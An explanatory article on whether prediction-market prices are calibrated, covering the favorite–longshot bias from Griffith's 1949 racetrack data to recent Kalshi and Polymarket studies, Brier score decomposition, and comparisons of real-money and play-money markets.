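# Are prediction market prices calibrated? The favorite–longshot bias and the platforms' records

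## How can one test whether a betting price is a true probability?

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum, here one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. People trade these contracts on events such as elections, football games and economic statistics. News organizations quote the prices as forecasts, so a contract at 30 cents becomes "a 30% chance". That figure is the contract's implied probability. To test whether implied probabilities are accurate, one checks whether prices are calibrated, meaning that events priced at 30 cents happen about 30% of the time, and likewise at other prices.

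The best-known departure from calibration is the favorite–longshot bias, in which bets on longshots (outcomes priced as unlikely) return less per dollar than bets on favorites (outcomes priced as likely). Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1940s, first at racetracks and most recently on the prediction-market platforms Kalshi and Polymarket.

Someone who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning expects a contract that pays $1 on a win to pay 40 cents on average. At 30 cents she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 20% sells, which pushes it down. The price settles where the two sides balance, and this is the reason for reading it as a probability. In their survey *Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) say this reading holds only if traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about their average gain and not about the size of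 the gamble. They thought this assumption reasonable for the small sums people usually stake. It is less reasonable when the event itself changes what a dollar is worth to the traders. For example, a contract that pays out in a depression could sell for more than its probability, because people need money more then.

The theory gives a reason to expect calibration but doesn't guarantee it. One can test for it by sorting a large number of contracts with known outcomes by price, then calculating what share of each group paid out. Plotting that share against the price gives a calibration curve, which follows the diagonal if calibration is perfect. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, drew such a curve for the Iowa Electronic Markets, the small real-money election markets that the University of Iowa has run since 1988. They grouped prices into 2.5-cent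 ranges and found that events priced between 20 and 30 cents happened less often than the prices implied.

It is also easy to overcount the evidence in their chart. A contract that trades for months passes through many prices, so one election can contribute to points all along the curve. Wolfers and Zitzewitz widened their error bars to allow for this. Because neighboring groups contain many of the same contracts, as they warned, five consecutive points below the diagonal may provide little more evidence than one.

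### What one upset can tell

In August 2026, both Kalshi and Polymarket gave Francesca Hong roughly a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, but David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied that "5% is not 0%" (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*).

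The reply is self-serving but correct. If prices are calibrated, one in 20 of the favorites at 95 cents loses, and a platform whose 95-cent favorites never lost would be miscalibrated. But the same reply is available after any single upset, so it isn't evidence that the price was right. Only the results of many contracts can show that. If the true rate is 95%, the share of winners among 100 independent contracts has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which makes 95% hard to tell from 92%. Getting the standard error down to one point takes about 475 contracts. Hong's contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket concerned the same election, so they aren't even two independent results.

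Grigera Naón lists two more misses from 2026. Spencer Pratt, a reality-television personality, had about a 75% chance of advancing from the Los Angeles mayoral primary and finished third. Representative Thomas Massie had a similar chance in his Kentucky primary and lost. The three upsets don't show that the prices were wrong, even though their chances multiply to about 0.3%, because the contests were selected for being upsets. A fair test would include every primary with a favorite at 75 or 95 cents, including those that nobody wrote about because the favorite won.

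Josh Marshall made a different complaint about Wisconsin, where every recent poll had put Hong at least 20 points ahead. In Talking Points Memo's *‘Prediction’ Markets Get Trounced in Hong’s Defeat* (2026), he argued that the prices were just "emanations of the polls". As evidence, he pointed to how the prices swung back and forth once the count had shown the polls to be wrong. Marshall may be right, but a calibration curve can't show whether prices add information, because prices copied from good polls would also be well calibrated.

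### One error, three sizes

Suppose someone buys 100 different contracts at 8 cents each, and someone else takes the opposite side of each at 92 cents, with no fees. Five of the first buyer's contracts pay.

| | Longshot side | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 8 cents | 92 cents |
| Cost of 100 contracts | $8 | $92 |
| Contracts that pay | 5 | 95 |
| Probability error | −3 points | +3 points |
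| Return | −37.5% | about +3.3% |

The probability error is how often the event happened minus the implied probability, in percentage points. The return is the average gain or loss per dollar for a buyer who holds the contract until the outcome is known. It equals the probability error divided by the price. If an event happens three percentage points less often than the price implies, a buyer loses more than a third of his money at 8 cents but only 6% at 50 cents.

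The same error can look large in returns, which racetrack studies usually report, and small on a calibration curve, which studies of prediction markets often report. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, found that bets on American horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked. A horse at exactly 100/1 has an implied probability just under 1%, so a 61% loss means that it wins about 0.4% of the time. The error is 0.6 points, some of it due to the track's cut, and would be almost invisible on an ordinary calibration curve. The return is the better measure for a bettor, but an error of 0.6 points is usually acceptable to someone who only wants to know how likely the event is.

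A third measure, the Brier score, grades each forecast separately. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In the example above, a forecast of 8% scores 0.0484, and a forecast of 5%, the correct rate, would have scored 0.0475. The longshot buyer lost 37.5% of his money, but the pricing error behind that loss adds only 0.0009 to the Brier score.

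### Is calibration too easy a test?

In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) calls calibration "kind of a dumb standard" for evaluating prediction markets. He was responding to a widely shared 2026 study of calibration by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues. In a sport without draws, a market that priced every team at 50 cents in every game would be perfectly calibrated, because one of the two teams wins each game, but it would give no information about who would win. A market that gave one team a 100% chance in every game and was wrong in 1% of games would be slightly less well calibrated but far more useful.

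Decker prefers the Brier score, which one can split into three parts. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability pₖ into group k. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in the group, oₖ the share of its events that happened, N the total number of forecasts and ō the share of all the events that happened. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term, reliability, is the average squared calibration error, and zero is perfect. The second, resolution, measures how much outcome rates differ between the groups. It is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the events and is largest, at 0.25, when half of them happen.

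If a forecaster says 50% for each of 100 even contests, the reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so the score is the full 0.25. If a better-informed forecaster says 80% for 50 of them and 20% for the other 50, and 40 of the first group and 10 of the second happen, reliability is still zero. But each group's rate is now 0.3 away from the overall 0.5, so resolution is 0.09 and the score falls to 0.16. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second knows anything about the individual contests. Decker's overconfident market, which misses 1% of the time, would score 0.01.

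His point about information is right, so a good calibration curve alone is weak evidence that a market forecasts well. Calibration still tests whether a reader can take the price at face value, and whether a trader who knows only the price could profit from a simple rule such as "sell everything at 8 cents". The favorite–longshot bias is a claim about that second question. The total Brier score can obscure such a bias. As the 8-cent example shows, a bias large enough to ruin a bettor may change the score only in the fourth decimal place. Comparing raw Brier scores across different sets of questions is also risky because, given the uncertainty term, a market that handles mostly lopsided questions will tend to get a lower score than one that handles close contests, whatever the skill of its traders.

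### Whose probability is it?

An older objection is that a price reveals less about traders' beliefs than most researchers had assumed, as Manski (2004) found in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*.

His model has risk-neutral traders, each with a fixed budget unrelated to his or her belief. Each trader stakes the whole budget on whichever side looks cheap. Suppose the contract on an event costs 75 cents and the contract against it 25 cents. The market issues the two in equal numbers, so three quarters of the money must be on the event happening. Since budgets are unrelated to beliefs, three quarters of the traders must think its probability is above 75%. In general the price π solves

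π = P(q > π)

where q is a trader's belief and the right-hand side is the share of traders whose belief is above the price.

That condition allows a wide range of average beliefs. The average is lowest, at about 56%, when the optimistic three quarters of traders are barely above 75% and the rest are at zero. It is highest, at about 94%, when the optimists are certain and the rest are just under 75%. In general, at a price of π, the average belief can be anywhere between π² and 2π − π². This range is widest at a price of 50 cents and narrow near zero or one dollar.

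Wolfers and Zitzewitz answered Manski in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006). In Manski's model, traders bet everything they have even if they disagree only slightly with the price. Risk-averse traders stake less when their disagreement is small. If they have logarithmic utility (a standard form of risk aversion in which an extra dollar matters less the richer one is) and their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, the price equals the average belief exactly. With other common forms of risk aversion, and beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief. Manski's assumptions gave the largest gaps of any they tried. He had himself warned that his result might not hold under other assumptions, so the dispute is a narrow one about how people actually size their bets.

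The dispute hardly matters for calibration. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argued that nobody had needed the price to be the average belief, because the claim was that the price predicts the event. A calibration curve compares prices with outcomes and doesn't involve beliefs. If Manski's mechanism, risk aversion, or anything else pushes prices away from the true frequencies, the curve will leave the diagonal, but it won't show which of them is responsible.

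### Griffith at the racetrack

Manski noted that his equation also describes betting on a two-horse race if the track takes no cut. Testing began at the racetrack, decades before the first online prediction markets. Snowberg and Wolfers credit Richard Griffith, a psychologist at the University of Kentucky, with discovering the favorite–longshot bias in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949).

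American tracks used parimutuel betting, in which all stakes form a pool that the winners share after the track takes its cut. In *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, Whelan (2026) gives the example of a $1,000 pool with a 10% cut, which leaves $900 to pay out. If bettors put $450 on the winning horse, each dollar bet on it returns $2. These odds come entirely from how the bettors divide their money, with no bookmaker setting them.

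Write D for the total payout per dollar on a winning bet, stake included. One can then recover each horse's share of the pool from the odds alone:

share of the pool on horse i = (1/Dᵢ) ÷ (1/D₁ + 1/D₂ + … + 1/Dₙ)

Dividing each horse's 1/D by the sum of 1/D for all the horses in the race removes the track's cut. In Whelan's example, a payout of $2 implies a 50% probability, but the horse attracted only 45% of the money. With a 10% cut, the raw figures add up to about 111%, and dividing 50% by that sum gives the horse's 45% share of the pool. In parimutuel betting, this share corresponds to a contract price, and it equals the horse's chance of winning if bettors as a group judge the horses correctly.

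Griffith counted the horses and winners at each level of odds in 519 races from the 1947 spring meetings at Churchill Downs, Belmont and Hialeah. For some odds groups, he added 867 races run at all tracks in the first eight days of August 1947. He scaled up the counts in the remaining groups, which included the longest odds, to represent the same total of 1,386 races.

His test multiplied the number of winners in each group of horses by their payout, counting the stake and after correction for the track's cut. If the betting implied the right probabilities, the result should equal the number of horses entered. For example, if 100 horses run at a payout of 5, then 20 should win, and 20 times 5 is 100. A larger product means that the horses won more often than the betting implied, and a smaller one means that they won less often.

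Griffith plotted entries and winners times odds as curves on a single chart. With the odds as actually paid, winners times odds fell below entries in every group, so bettors lost money at all odds. He then corrected for the cut, which averaged 13%, and for "breakage", the track's rounding of payouts down to the nearest nickel or dime. The corrected curves crossed at a payout of 6.1 (5.1 to 1 on the track's board, which leaves out the returned stake), which Griffith translated into a probability of 0.16. Horses with a better chance than that drew too little money, since they won more often than the betting implied, while horses with a worse chance won less often and drew too much.

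Griffith seems to have been at least as impressed by how close together the lines were. He concluded that the odds correctly reflected the horses' chances on average, but with a systematic bias.

Griffith's statistics are thin by modern standards. He gave no margins of error, and his figures for the longest odds, where winners are scarcest, came from the smaller set of races. But he got nearly the same curves, with the crossing at 0.18, when he repeated the count on all the races of August 1934. Griffith reported in *A Footnote on Horse Race Betting* that the psychologist William McGlothlin had confirmed the result in 1956. Snowberg and Wolfers later plotted Griffith's figures beside those from more than five million American starts between 1992 and 2001, and found the same pattern.

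Griffith was interested in the psychology of bettors, and he treated the odds as a "psychological probability" and the share of winners as the true one. A year earlier, the psychologists Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta had run a laboratory experiment in which people bid for uncertain prizes. They bid too much for small chances and too little for large ones, with the switch between 0.05 and 0.25. Griffith's switch point of 0.16 fell inside that range, and he took this as a sign that the tendency might be universal.

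Griffith was less satisfied with the existing explanation, which tied the switching point to the geometric mean of the chances people faced and possibly to how much money they had. The geometric mean of the track odds corresponded to a probability of only about 0.095. Bettors in the Depression year of 1934 were also much poorer than those of 1947, yet the switching point was nearly the same. Griffith suspected that it was a fixed feature of how people handle probabilities. He left open whether the tilt was "a constant error in the judgment of odds" or "a preference of odds", meaning whether bettors misjudge longshots or simply like them. Economists were still designing tests to separate the two explanations sixty years later.

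## Why are longshots overpriced, and does it still happen on Kalshi and Polymarket?

Snowberg and Wolfers used the official records of about 6.4 million starts in American horse races to find out which of Griffith's two explanations was right. Betting on horses at random lost 23% of the money staked. Betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%, betting at odds between 4/1 and 9/1 lost about 18%, and betting at 100/1 or longer lost 61%. Returns fell in the same way as the odds lengthened in Australia and in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds.

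Two models can produce this pattern. In the first, bettors know each horse's true chance of winning but enjoy risk, so they accept a lower average return for a chance at a big win. In the second, bettors care only about their average gain but overestimate small chances.

Let p be a horse's true chance of winning and O its odds, so that a winning $1 bet earns O dollars and returns the stake. Let U(O) be what winning is worth to the bettor, on a scale where losing the bet is worth 0 and not betting is worth 1. Let π(p) be the chance as the bettor perceives it. If bettors are just willing to bet at the going odds, then

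taste for risk: p × U(O) = 1

misperception: π(p) × (O + 1) = 1

A horse at 100/1 wins about 0.39% of the time. The first equation holds if U, the value bettors place on winning at those odds, is about 260, compared with 101 for a bettor indifferent to risk. The second holds if π, the chance of winning that bettors perceive, is about 1% instead of 0.39%. Because U and π can take whatever value is needed at each level of odds, either model can fit the returns on win bets perfectly, so more data on those bets, even from millions of races, can't distinguish the models.

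### The price of an exacta

Snowberg and Wolfers separated the models by looking at a second kind of bet. An exacta names the horses that will finish first and second, in order. They fitted U and π to the bets to win, and then used each to predict the odds E on an exacta with horse A first and horse B second:

taste for risk: U(E) = U(O_A) × U(O_B|A)

misperception: E + 1 = (O_A + 1) × (O_B|A + 1)

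Here O_B|A is the odds on B finishing second if A wins. A risk-loving bettor considers only the overall chance and the payout, so an exacta should have the same odds as a single horse with the same chance. Most exactas are unlikely to win, so they should be as overpriced as longshots. In the misperception model, the bettor separately judges A's chance of winning and B's chance of finishing second if A wins. If both horses are at middling odds, where perceptions are fairly accurate, the exacta avoids most of the overpricing seen in longshots.

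If horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1, the odds imply that their chances of winning are 1/5 and 1/10. If A wins, B's chance of coming second is 0.1/0.8, or 1/8. The misperception model puts the chance of A first and B second at 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40, which means odds of 39/1. For the reverse order, A's chance of coming second is 0.2/0.9, or 2/9, so the model gives 1/10 × 2/9 = 1/45, or 44/1. The actual average odds on such exactas were also 39/1 and 44/1.

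The misperception model's prices were off by 28.0% on average across 197,551 exactas, against 34.3% for the taste-for-risk model, and were closer to the actual price in 57.9% of cases. They were also closer in 71.1% of cases for trifectas, which name the first three horses in order. The misperception model was still more accurate when Snowberg and Wolfers estimated the chances of finishing second directly from past races. Its advantage was consistent but not overwhelming, since its average error on exactas was still large and neither model did well at long odds.

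The test also assumes that bettors judge an exacta in two steps. If they instead misjudge its overall chance in one step, treating a 2% exacta just as they treat a 2% horse, the misperception model predicts the same prices as the taste for risk. Snowberg and Wolfers defend the two-step version with laboratory experiments in which people failed to combine the stages of a gamble. They also concede that π could describe a taste for certain kinds of gambles instead of a mistake. Griffith's question is therefore only partly settled, because the evidence counts against a taste that depends only on the overall chance and the payout but doesn't prove that bettors misjudge the horses' chances.

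### Could the bias arise without misjudgment?

The bias can appear even if the median trader estimates the chances correctly. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, trace this idea to the economist Mukhtar Ali, whose 1977 model of racetrack betting works like Manski's. When a favorite's price is 75 cents in such a model, the median trader thinks its chance of winning is higher than 75%. If that estimate is right, the favorite is too cheap and the contract against it is too expensive.

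Private information can also make longshots overpriced in a parimutuel pool. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) starts from the fact that bettors can't revise their bets after seeing the final odds. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) give an example with two horses where each bettor has a two-thirds chance of backing the winner. Suppose one horse attracts exactly one more bet than the other. The remaining bets cancel out, so the leading horse has a two-thirds chance of winning, however many people bet. Its share of the pool is also two thirds if it has two of three bets, but only 50.5% if it has 51 of 101. With many bettors, then, the favorite wins more often than its share of the money implies.

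When bettors have very little information, the bias reverses and favorites are overpriced. In a lottery, for example, every number has the same chance of being drawn, but a popular number pays less because more winners share the prize. This theory fits the racetrack better than Kalshi or Polymarket, where traders see the price before accepting it.

Page and Clemen explain the bias by traders' reluctance to tie up money until a distant outcome. Suppose traders would need $1.10 at resolution to give up $1 today. At 90 cents, someone buys the favorite only if she thinks its chance is above 99%. The opposite side costs 10 cents, so a buyer needs to think its chance is above only 11%. This deters more potential buyers of the favorite than of the longshot, and the favorite's price falls toward 50 cents.

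They tested this on 1,787 contracts from the online exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The gaps were larger more than 100 days before resolution. These results fit the theory, except that prices very close to zero or one dollar looked accurate, while the model predicts a bias there too. Delay can't explain the bias at the racetrack, because a race is over within minutes.

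### Kalshi

Delay can't explain much of the bias on Kalshi either. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts from the platform's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They used the last price before closing and earlier prices up to ten days before, for a total of 313,972 prices, counting both sides of each trade. Cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones slightly more often. The researchers' fitted line implies that a contract that pays if an event happens wins about 3.4% of the time at 5 cents and 96.5% at 95 cents.

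Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees, while buyers who paid more than 50 cents made small gains. The average contract lost about 20% before fees, even though traders only exchange money with one another, because the average counts every contract equally regardless of its price. An 8-cent contract counts as much as the 92-cent contract on the other side, but its percentage loss is much larger than the other contract's percentage gain.

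Kalshi's records also identify the maker, who posted the offer, and the taker, who accepted it. Makers lost 9.6% on the average contract and takers 31.5%. Takers lost more partly because they bought 56.5% of the contracts at 10 cents or less, and partly because only they paid a fee at the time. The fee was almost 7% of the stake at 5 cents but about a third of 1% at 95 cents.

The rest of the explanation is that takers tend to have the most extreme beliefs. Suppose a trader can buy a contract now for 10 cents plus a fee of 0.6 cents, or offer 7 cents with a 60% chance that someone accepts. If she thinks the event has a 12% chance, she expects to gain 1.4 cents by buying now and 3 cents by posting the offer, so she posts it. If she thinks the chance is 25%, she expects to gain 14.4 cents by buying now and 10.8 cents by posting the offer, so she buys now. Bürgi and colleagues built a model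 of the market from such choices.

Bürgi and colleagues found that disagreement among traders alone didn't reproduce their data. When their model assumed that beliefs were right on average, makers profited from takers' extreme views, most of all on cheap contracts, but real makers lost money on those contracts. The model fitted well once average beliefs moved about 9% of the way from the true probability toward 50%, so that people put a 5% event at about 9%. They conclude that explaining the data requires some misjudgment, but only a modest amount. They acknowledge that the unbiased version fails because the model assumes beliefs are equally spread out at every probability, so their conclusion depends on that simplification.

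Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, often within days. Returns like that should attract traders who compete the profit away. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the amounts on offer were too small to interest professionals and the returns were too variable, with a standard deviation of 33%. Traders may also have been unaware of the pattern. The bias was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, but it hadn't disappeared.

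### Polymarket's answer depends on the grouping

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) is the largest study so far, covering 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. It defines longshots as purchases below 10 cents and favorites as purchases at 90 cents or more, and calculates returns before fees as if every buyer had held until the market resolved.

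| What counts equally | Return on longshots | 95% interval | Return on favorites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

An "event" here is a heading on the site, such as a presidential election, with a separate contract for each candidate. Averaging returns by event instead of by contract can change the sign of the result. If one event has a single contract that returns 20% and another has nine contracts that each lose 10%, the average contract loses 7% but the average event gains 5%.

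Something similar happened on Polymarket, where events with more than 25 contracts made up under 1% of the events but about 15% of the contracts with longshot purchases. Longshot contracts in these events lost 34% on average. Weighting every event equally removes most of their influence, and that alone changes the overall return from −6.3% to +4.0%. But losses didn't rise steadily with the number of contracts in an event, since longshots in events with two to five contracts gained.

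The return falls sharply again when each dollar counts equally, because people spent the most on longshots in the events where their returns were worst. A few heavily traded events can dominate the total, which makes the interval wide and the −19.3% a poor estimate of what longshot buyers should expect in future.

Very cheap contracts cause much of this instability. Buyers of longshots paid 1.17 cents per contract on average, and at that price a win rate 0.23 percentage points below the price is enough for a 19% loss. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe dropped purchases at 2 cents or less, along with favorites at 99 cents or more, longshots returned −23.8% per dollar, with an interval from −34.7% to −12.8%. The gain per event also depends on the cut-off, and becomes a 4.9% loss if longshots include everything below 20 cents. The evidence for overpricing is therefore stronger than the first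 table suggests, at least between 2 and 10 cents.

### Politics and crypto against sports

The bias is clearest in politics and cryptocurrency. Political longshots lost 16.3% when each contract counted equally and 46.2% when each dollar counted equally. Crypto longshots lost 14.8% and 12.6% on the same two measures. Favorites made money in both categories, and none of the confidence intervals for these returns includes zero.

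Sports longshots gained 2.4% per contract and 18.1% per dollar. Both intervals include zero, so this is better evidence that the usual bias is absent than that it has reversed. Sports favorites lost 0.23% per contract but showed no loss per dollar. Sports made up about half of the contracts with longshot purchases, so any Polymarket-wide average depends heavily on how many games the platform lists.

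*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) cites earlier studies that found a reversed bias in betting on baseball and hockey. Its own data, 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and hockey games in spring 2026, show neither the usual bias nor the reversed one for most of a game. But in the last ten minutes before trading closed, hockey contracts at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Some of that may come from measuring time backward from the end of the game. If a trailing team ties the score, the game goes on, so successful comebacks tend to fall outside the last ten minutes. Traders couldn't have known in advance which games would continue.

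Moshrefi also examined parlays, contracts that pay only if several bets all win. Typical prices matched the product of the individual prices for up to four bets, but were 7% above it for eight and 22% above it for ten. The individual bets were well calibrated at the time, so the step-by-step misjudgment that Snowberg and Wolfers found in exactas can't be the reason. Moshrefi suspects a markup on the parlay itself, but can't rule out that buyers pay extra for lottery-like payoffs.

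In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) found that longshots in temperature markets were overpriced mainly well before the outcome. In the last twelve hours, favorites were overpriced, and by a much larger margin.

### Which explanations lose ground?

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on longshots even where, under some simple explanations, there should be none. When they divided accounts into five groups by past activity, every group lost money on longshots, from 38.3% per dollar among the least experienced to 21.6% among the most. Both makers and takers lost money, and losses also appeared in markets without fees. Losses per dollar were largest in the group of markets with the most previous trading, so the bias isn't confined to contracts that few people trade.

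They also tested whether cash requirements keep people from selling overpriced longshots. In some events with only one possible winner, Polymarket lets a single dollar back a set of contracts, so selling takes less cash. Longshot losses were no smaller in those events, at 7.8% per contract against 5.9% elsewhere. This evidence is weak because the arrangement exists only in events with several outcomes, which also differ from other events in what people bet on and how.

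Misperception explains prices on Polymarket less well than it explained odds at the racetrack. Polymarket's probability errors were largest in the middle of the price range, at −5.9 points for prices just above 35 cents and +7.3 points just above 60 cents. Below 10 cents, they were at most about half a point and changed sign from one price to the next. In the model that fits Kalshi, by contrast, average beliefs are 4 points too high for a 5% event and only 1.4 points too high for a 35% event. If people generally misjudge probabilities, the errors should also show up in sports.

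Some people do keep buying longshots, as a taste for risk would suggest. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past preference for longshots made up 26.6% of the next month's spending on them. These accounts lost 22.0 cents per dollar, while everyone else lost 20.3 cents. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe take this as evidence against the idea that a fixed group of gamblers bears the losses. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a taste for risk causes the high prices. If enthusiasts push up the price of a longshot, everyone who buys it at that price gets the same bad deal, whether or not they like risk.

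Differing beliefs fit these test results more easily. If a longshot's price reflects the views of whoever is most optimistic about that particular event, the buyers who overpay will change from market to market and will sometimes include experienced traders. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe consider this explanation consistent with their results but didn't test it, because trading records don't show what traders believed.

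## Does betting real money make prices more accurate than play money?

Buyers of overpriced longshots on Kalshi and Polymarket lose real money, so cash stakes don't guarantee accurate prices. Cash stakes might still make prices more accurate than play money does, which is platform currency that traders can't cash out, though it may earn them prizes or rank.

The case for real money is that it rewards knowledge. Someone who can earn thousands of dollars by knowing more than other traders has a reason to do research and to bet more when she is surer of the answer. People who bet idly lose money and should eventually stop.

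The argument for play money is that it gives better forecasters more influence over the price. People who bet more move the price more, and in a real-money market they may bet more simply because they are rich. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and Galebach (2004), in *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*, point out that wealth can come from an inheritance or from skills unrelated to forecasting. On a play-money exchange, traders can become rich only by forecasting well.

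The 2024 US presidential election was an extreme example of a trader buying influence over prices. A French trader known as Theo bet an estimated $30 million to $75 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket. Just before the vote, real-money markets put Trump's chance of winning at about 60%, while Metaculus, a forecasting platform without trading, and Manifold, a mostly play-money market, were near 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* (2024) estimated that Polymarket would have been at about 54% without Theo, and argued that the true probability shouldn't depend on how he chose to spend his money.

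Trump won, but one result hardly tests the argument. Suppose someone was 90% sure that Trump's chance of winning was 50%, and thought there was a 10% chance that it was 60%. By Bayes' theorem, his victory should lower her confidence in the 50% figure only to 88%.

### A season of football

The best-known comparison began as a bet in 2003 between Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran the play-money exchange NewsFutures, and Justin Wolfers, who argued that prediction markets needed real money. They bet a French wine against a Californian one on whose kind of market would forecast better, as Servan-Schreiber recounts in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026). They chose TradeSports, an Irish exchange aimed at Americans, as the real-money market.

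Servan-Schreiber and colleagues studied 208 National Football League games played between September 4 and December 8, 2003, using each market's last price before noon US Eastern time on game day. Each exchange had about 10,000 active members. TradeSports customers traded an average of $7,530 per contract, and a typical game on NewsFutures attracted about 100 traders. NewsFutures gave more play money to anyone who ran low, which weakens the link between wealth and past success. But its most successful traders had up to 20,000 times the starting amount, and the richest could bid for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

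Both markets looked well calibrated. On TradeSports, favorites had an average price of 65.1 out of 100, and 135 of the 208 won, or 64.9% (the paper prints 65.9%, which doesn't match its own count). On NewsFutures, favorites had an average price of 65.6, and 139 won, or 66.8%. These winning rates have a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the sample is too small to rule out a bias of a few points.

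The measures of error were also nearly identical. The table gives the paper's quadratic score as a Brier score, and its last column is for the average forecast of people in an online football contest.

| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) | Contest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of the losing team | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.443 |
| Brier score | 0.2190 | 0.2189 | 0.2267 |
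| Average log of the winner's price (closer to zero is better) | −0.631 | −0.631 | −0.649 |

To test whether the small differences between the markets could be due to chance, the researchers randomly swapped the two markets' forecasts 10,000 times and counted how often the actual gap was larger than the gap after swapping. A figure above 95% would have suggested a real difference. The figure was 62.3% for the first measure in the table and below 3% for the others.

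Against 1,947 people in the ProbabilityFootball contest, NewsFutures finished the season 6th and TradeSports 8th. The average of the contestants' forecasts ranked 39th, so combining opinions without a market was enough to beat almost every individual.

One of their tests slightly favored real money. Trading on TradeSports according to NewsFutures' prices would have returned 4.8%, while trading on NewsFutures according to TradeSports' prices would have returned 8.0%. Another test gave only weak evidence that the two markets were equally accurate. When the researchers predicted winners from both prices at once, the best weights were 0.50 for TradeSports and 0.51 for NewsFutures, but the standard errors were over 0.7, so the data were also consistent with giving all the weight to either market.

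The two markets agreed so closely that a difference in their accuracy is hard to detect. Their prices differed by an average of 3.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.8. With disagreements of that size, the difference between the two Brier scores has a standard error of roughly 0.003 over 208 games. One market could therefore have been better by up to about 0.006 without the test detecting it, which is most of the 0.008 by which both markets beat the contest average.

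Even if TradeSports had given the exact probability for every game, the expected difference would have been only about 0.002, and detecting it would take about 1,800 games, or seven regular seasons. One season is therefore too short to show that the markets were equally accurate, though it does show that someone who wanted a football forecast would have got much the same one from either.

It also provides little evidence about subjects that people follow less closely. Newspapers and television analyze football teams every day, so traders don't need the prospect of profit to become well informed. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that accuracy depends on a motivated and knowledgeable community, and that money is only one way to attract one.

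### Beyond team sports

E. S. Rosenbloom and William Notz replied in 2006 with a study of a wider range of events. Gruca, Berg and Cipriano (2008) summarize the results in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*. Real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets at predicting whether the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a US stock index, would rise or fall each day, and at predicting a small mixed group of events that included tennis, golf and politics. Rosenbloom and Notz found no significant difference for baseball, basketball and hockey.

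Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that traders in both kinds of market can copy bookmakers' odds on team sports, but that where no such odds exist, people with better information go to real-money markets, where they can profit from it. This explanation fits the Dow better than tennis and golf, since bookmakers also take bets on those sports. It also offers another explanation for the football result, because two markets that both start from bookmakers' odds will be about equally accurate whether their traders stake real money or play money. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues thought simple copying was unlikely because prices differed between the markets they compared, but traders could have started from the same odds and adjusted them slightly.

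Rosenbloom and Notz also used the argument about earned influence in favor of real money. They argued that losing traders in a real-money market eventually run out of cash and leave, while a play-money market keeps them. That is a fair objection to NewsFutures, which topped up its losers' accounts, but a weaker one to a platform that doesn't.

Gruca and colleagues compared box-office forecasts from the real-money Iowa Electronic Markets and the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange for 19 films released between 1998 and 2007. The average percentage error was 41% for real money and 31% for play money, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). However, the Iowa markets weren't a strong example of real money, because they were open only to people with a university affiliation, and in nine of them all the traders were students who had been given $5 or $10.

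If successful players gain influence in a play-money market, its forecasts should improve over time. Gruca and colleagues tested this on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, using 568 films released between 1999 and 2002, and found no significant improvement. They suspected that a large influx of new players had diluted the influence of the successful ones.

All these studies compare different websites, so the traders differ as well as the currency. *Real-Money vs. Play-Money Forecasting Accuracy in Online Prediction Markets* (Deimer and Poblete, 2010) avoided part of this problem by using iPredict, a New Zealand exchange that offered both kinds of contract. Over all 44,169 trades, play money was slightly but not significantly more accurate. Among contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate.

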